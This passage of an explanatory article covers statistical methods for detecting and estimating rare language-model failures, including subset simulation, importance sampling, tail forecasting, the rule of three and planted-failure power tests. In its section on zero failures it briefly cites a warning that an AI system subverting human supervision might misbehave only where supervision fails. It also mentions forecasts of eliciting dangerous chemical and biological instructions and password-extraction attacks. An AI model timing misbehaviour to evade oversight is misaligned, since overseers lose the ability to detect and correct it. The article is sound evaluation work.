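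Running the original 11 prompts again can show whether the failure depends on the prompt. If the model fails in 30 of 100 new replies to one of them, it does, and the tester can vary the wording to find out what triggers the failure. These replies shouldn't count towards the confirmation or the failure rate, since the tester chose the prompts because they had produced failures.

### Ruling out faults in the data

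A region can pass the fresh test and still reflect a fault in how the tester collected the data. The Poisson formula treats the 11 outputs as independent events, but they might all come from one person who sent nearly the same prompt 11 times. Counting users or conversations instead of outputs prevents this error.

The stored log helps to check other explanations. If all the flagged replies came from one server, the cause is probably that server rather than the model's weights. It may still be a failure for users, as Claude's stray Thai characters were, but the remedy is different. The old model should also answer the fresh prompts with the same tools and settings. If its replies show the excess too, the cause is probably the environment or the prompts.

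Simulated tools can cause failures that wouldn't occur with real tools, and can hide failures that would. Williams and colleagues tested how realistic their simulation was for OpenAI's coding agent, using a language model to simulate the tools. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. After that, the model picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Because a simulation can be realistic on average but unrealistic in particular cases, a tester could run the same check on the flagged replies alone.

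### Deciding whether a difference is a failure

Even a difference with a real cause in the model may be harmless. Its p-value would be the same whether the extra replies contained a dangerous dose or a table. Harm also depends on the product, since a table that is convenient on a screen can be a nuisance to someone listening to the reply.

Somebody therefore has to read examples and judge them against a standard. Williams and colleagues set rules in advance for approving a new type of misbehaviour, and made approval a separate step from discovery. This is a good precaution because people who have spent weeks on a search will want to have found something. The judges should know the subject, so a pharmacist should read a cluster of replies about medicines. They should read the flagged replies blind, mixed with normal ones.

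A language model can sort the examples, but its labels shouldn't be final, since it may have the same fault or may mark an example as a failure only because of its style. A developer can decide that its own model's frequent mentions of goblins are harmless. When a failure could injure people outside the company, someone independent of the developer should also judge it, because the developer has a financial interest in the answer.

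The judges should describe the failure precisely enough that a scorer can check for it with a yes-or-no question. The tester can then count failures directly, including those outside the flagged region.

### The cost of plain sampling

If a failure has probability p and the tester draws n independent outputs, the estimated rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) ≈ √(p/n)

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million requires about 10 million outputs. The sample would contain about 100 failures, and the estimate would typically be off by 10%. A failure ten times rarer would need 100 million outputs for the same relative accuracy. Grading 10 million short replies would cost about $800 at the prices given earlier, plus the cost of generating them.

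The grader's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags one normal reply in 100,000. If the true failure rate is also one in 100,000, it would flag about 180 of the 10 million replies: 80 real failures and 100 false alarms. A person could recheck all 180 in three hours to remove the false alarms. The tester would then divide the remaining 80 by the 80% detection rate to recover the true count of 100. The tester can measure that detection rate by mixing known failures into the grader's input.

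A precise estimate from one set of prompts can still be wrong about real use. In 60 comparisons between simulated and real deployments, Williams and colleagues' predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. When a real rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, their predictions were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, and the median drift was larger than the median change between successive models. A reported rate should therefore come with the dates and source of its prompts.

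### Subset simulation

Rare-event estimation methods need fewer samples because they sample failures more often than they would normally occur, then correct the estimated rate to account for this. Subset simulation does this in a series of easier steps, and requires a severity score that rises gradually towards the failure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to chat models with a system called RareTrap. One of the failures they study is a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens, with length as the severity score. Let F be this event, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be milder events, each contained in the one before, ending with F_m = F. Then

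P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

A very small probability becomes a product of larger ones that are easier to measure. RareTrap starts with N = 1,000 random prompts and sets the first length threshold so that the longest 10% of replies exceed it. It keeps those 100 prompts and alters each of them slightly, several times over. When an altered prompt gives a reply below the threshold, RareTrap goes back to the previous version. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts that all exceed the first threshold, from which it sets the next one. The alterations follow a rule designed to keep the prompts representative of the original distribution above each threshold. If n_F of the final 1,000 replies reach the target length, the estimate is

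p̂ = p₀^(m−1) × n_F / N

where p₀ is 0.1, the share kept at each step.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, followed by the target of 20,000. About 335 of the last 1,000 replies reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.000335. This took 3,700 evaluations. At that rate, the expected number of such replies in a plain sample of the same size is only about one.

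The researchers tested 12 models, ten with public weights plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained an estimate for each. The results they advertise from as few as 200 evaluations come from cases in which at least 10% of the prompts caused the failure. In such cases RareTrap stops and reports the plain sampling estimate, so these results are no evidence for subset simulation. Estimating the rarer events in the main experiments took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. In four configurations, the average of five runs agreed with plain sampling. The researchers rightly limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

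They also warn that their probabilities are not deployment rates. RareTrap builds each prompt from 200 random numbers, which it converts into 40 tokens using the embeddings of a small "surrogate" model. Nothing in this procedure makes the prompts resemble users' questions, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of surrogate can also change the estimates substantially. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of a runaway reply was 54.5% with the model's own embeddings and 0.93% with those of a small Qwen model. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but a developer can't multiply them by the number of daily queries to predict how many failures users will see.

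The need for a gradual severity score is a bigger obstacle for many localised failures. Length is gradual, so a reply can come close to 20,000 tokens, but it is hard to define how close a reply came to misusing the browser. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities might use the probability of the faulty tool call as the score. Even then, the altered prompts might all descend from one kind of trigger and miss a second kind.

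### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling needs no intermediate steps. The tester draws outputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, then weights each one by how much more or less likely it is under the original distribution p:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is finding a good q, and three recent studies do this in different ways.

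In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues create unsafe versions of the model under test and sample replies to a given prompt from them. They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Plain sampling would have only about a 5% chance of producing one such failure in 500 replies.

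In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues vary the inputs instead. They use templates for school mathematics problems and learn which versions of each problem are most likely to cause errors. This reduced the number of model runs by up to a factor of 156. The method works well because a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from physics. They cut a reply at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject it according to a rule that favours extreme replies. They use this to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They report detailed estimates despite limited computing power, but the model has only about 8 million parameters, so this is an early demonstration.

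A tester can often get much of the benefit more simply, by testing many prompts of the kind on which the known failures occur. Suppose all the known failures occur on the 1% of prompts that ask for a currency conversion, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those. Testing 100,000 currency prompts would produce about 100 failures, as many as testing 10 million ordinary prompts. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the overall rate. The other 99% of prompts still need a separate sample, in case the failure also happens there.

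With all of these methods, if q almost never produces one variety of the failure, the estimate will usually leave that variety out, and the standard error won't reveal the omission. When an output of that variety does appear, its huge weight can dominate the estimate, as with the density ratios discussed earlier. A useful check is to compare the methods' estimates with those from plain sampling on a failure common enough for both to measure.

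### Forecasting from a small test

A tester may have to estimate the risk of a described failure before seeing it at all. The method that Anthropic published in February 2025 does this by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing the failure. For each prompt, the tester estimates the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the failure, and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

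Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Anthropic assumes that, for the highest scores,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

It fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p above one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. On a line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two thirds. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1.7%, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures.

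Anthropic tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. For multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, Anthropic reports an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

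In all of these experiments, the small test and the larger set of prompts came from the same distribution. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, much less than is needed to go from a small test to billions of queries.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic, with less encouraging results. It forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all 11 models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

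They show mathematically that part of the error is unavoidable noise and part comes from a tail that isn't straight, a problem much like the fragile tail fits described earlier. The forecast can also fail because the small test lacks a rare kind of prompt, since a line fitted to the other prompts contains no information about the rare ones. In their example, a game in which users try to extract a password from a model, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one.

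This is a severe limitation for localised failures, which often depend on a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its risks easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. This may help a developer, but it changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who needs to assess the model as it stands. Forecasting seems most useful when the tester already knows what triggers the failure and can include many such prompts in the test.

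### What zero failures rules out

As calculated earlier, a tester needs about 3/p outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate p. If somebody checks n independent outputs for a described failure and finds none, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 100,000 outputs contain no failures, the tester can rule out failure rates above about three per 100,000 with 95% confidence.

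The rule works only if the outputs are independent. With 1,000 replies to each of 100 prompts, n is 100,000 for a server fault that affects replies at random. But for a failure that depends on the prompt, n is effectively 100, so up to 3% of prompts could be vulnerable.

The rule also assumes that the tester would recognise every failure. If the tester recognises each one with probability R, the chance of recognising none is (1 − pR)ⁿ, and the limit becomes

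p ≈ 3/(nR)

When R is one half, the limit doubles to six per 100,000. When R is zero, as it is for a misused browser call that the tester's data don't record, there is no limit, and every reply could contain the failure.

R may be lowest for the most dangerous failures. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, warns that an AI system trying to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail. Drawing more outputs would make such a case more likely to appear in the sample but would not make it easier to recognise.

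Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour in real use. Under the plan described earlier, this empty search rules out any new type with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. If they recognised only half of the occurrences and still needed ten recognised cases, the limit would double to about 5.7 per 100,000.

The rule of three is even harder to justify for a search that compares regions. An empty result means that no region had a significant excess, but a region may contain several failures without having one.

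### Planting failures to measure sensitivity

An injection test measures what a search can detect by planting artificial failures in data that are otherwise normal. For the chat-model set-up described earlier, the tester can plant them in the dummy test sample, which the old model wrote:

1. Choose several types of failure, including past faults and new inventions. Someone other than the person running the search should choose them.
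2. Produce many examples of each type, for instance by instructing the old model to misbehave. Make some sets nearly identical and others varied in topic and wording.
3. Replace a small random share of the normal replies with these examples, keeping the prompts matched.
4. Run the complete search with the thresholds used for the real data, and record whether it flags a region containing the planted failures.
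5. Repeat with different random replacements and at different rates. The share of successful runs at each rate is the power.

A power of 90% estimated from 100 runs has a standard error of three percentage points. The smallest detectable rate is the lowest rate at which the power reaches a level chosen beforehand, such as 95%. It must be calculated separately for each type and spread of failure, because power can vary greatly between types, as it did for SparKer.

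We can calculate the power of a search over fixed regions without running it. Suppose the test sample has 100,000 outputs, and each of 100,000 regions is expected to hold one. The search reports any region with at least 11 outputs, which corresponds to a global significance of three sigma. The table assumes that the tester knows the expected counts exactly and that the planted failures divide evenly among the regions they occupy.

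| Planted failure | Regions occupied | Power at 10 per 100,000 | Smallest rate detected with 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical replies | 1 | 54% | 16 per 100,000 |
| One fault with five different wordings | 5 | Below 1% | 46 per 100,000 |
| One fault across 50 topics | 50 | Below 1% | About 270 per 100,000 |
| A fault that the representation does not record | Spread like normal replies | Below 1% | None |

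If this search finds nothing, the tester can say that it would probably have found a compact failure with a rate of 16 per 100,000. That rate is about five times the limit from the rule of three. For the same failure spread across 50 topics, the limit is about 90 times the rule-of-three limit. The search would miss the last type of failure however often it occurred.

With 1,000,000 outputs and the same regions, the table's limit for nearly identical replies would fall to about 3.3 per 100,000. For the fault spread across 50 topics, a representation that groups the failures in one region would help more, lowering the limit from 270 to 16 without any new replies.

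Planted failures can make a search look better than it is. If another model writes them, the search may detect that model's style instead of the fault, so the old model should write them where possible. The tester also shouldn't adjust the search until it finds every planted type and then report its power on those same types. A few types should stay hidden until the method is final.

An unknown failure may resemble none of the planted ones. But if the tester reports how spread out each planted type was and how many normal outputs shared its regions, readers can judge other kinds of failure by comparison.

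### What a report of a search should state

- The source and dates of the prompts, how many different prompts there were, how many replies each received, and which kinds of use the tester left out, such as attached files or long conversations.
- The models, settings and tools behind both samples, with any known differences from the real product.
- The size and origin of the reference sample, and the failures it could share with the test sample.
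- Every representation and search method tried, including those that found nothing, and which choices the tester made after seeing the data.
- The number of regions searched, the local and global p-values, and the method of correction.
- For each finding, the counts in the original and fresh samples, several complete examples, and the checks for data faults.
- Who judged whether the difference was harmful, what standard they used, whether they knew which model wrote each reply, and how often they disagreed.
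- The estimated rate with its uncertainty, the prompts to which it applies, the grader's error rates, and whether the figure comes from counting, rare-event estimation or a forecast.
- For an empty search, the smallest detectable rate for each planted type and spread, the power at that rate, and every planted type that the search missed.
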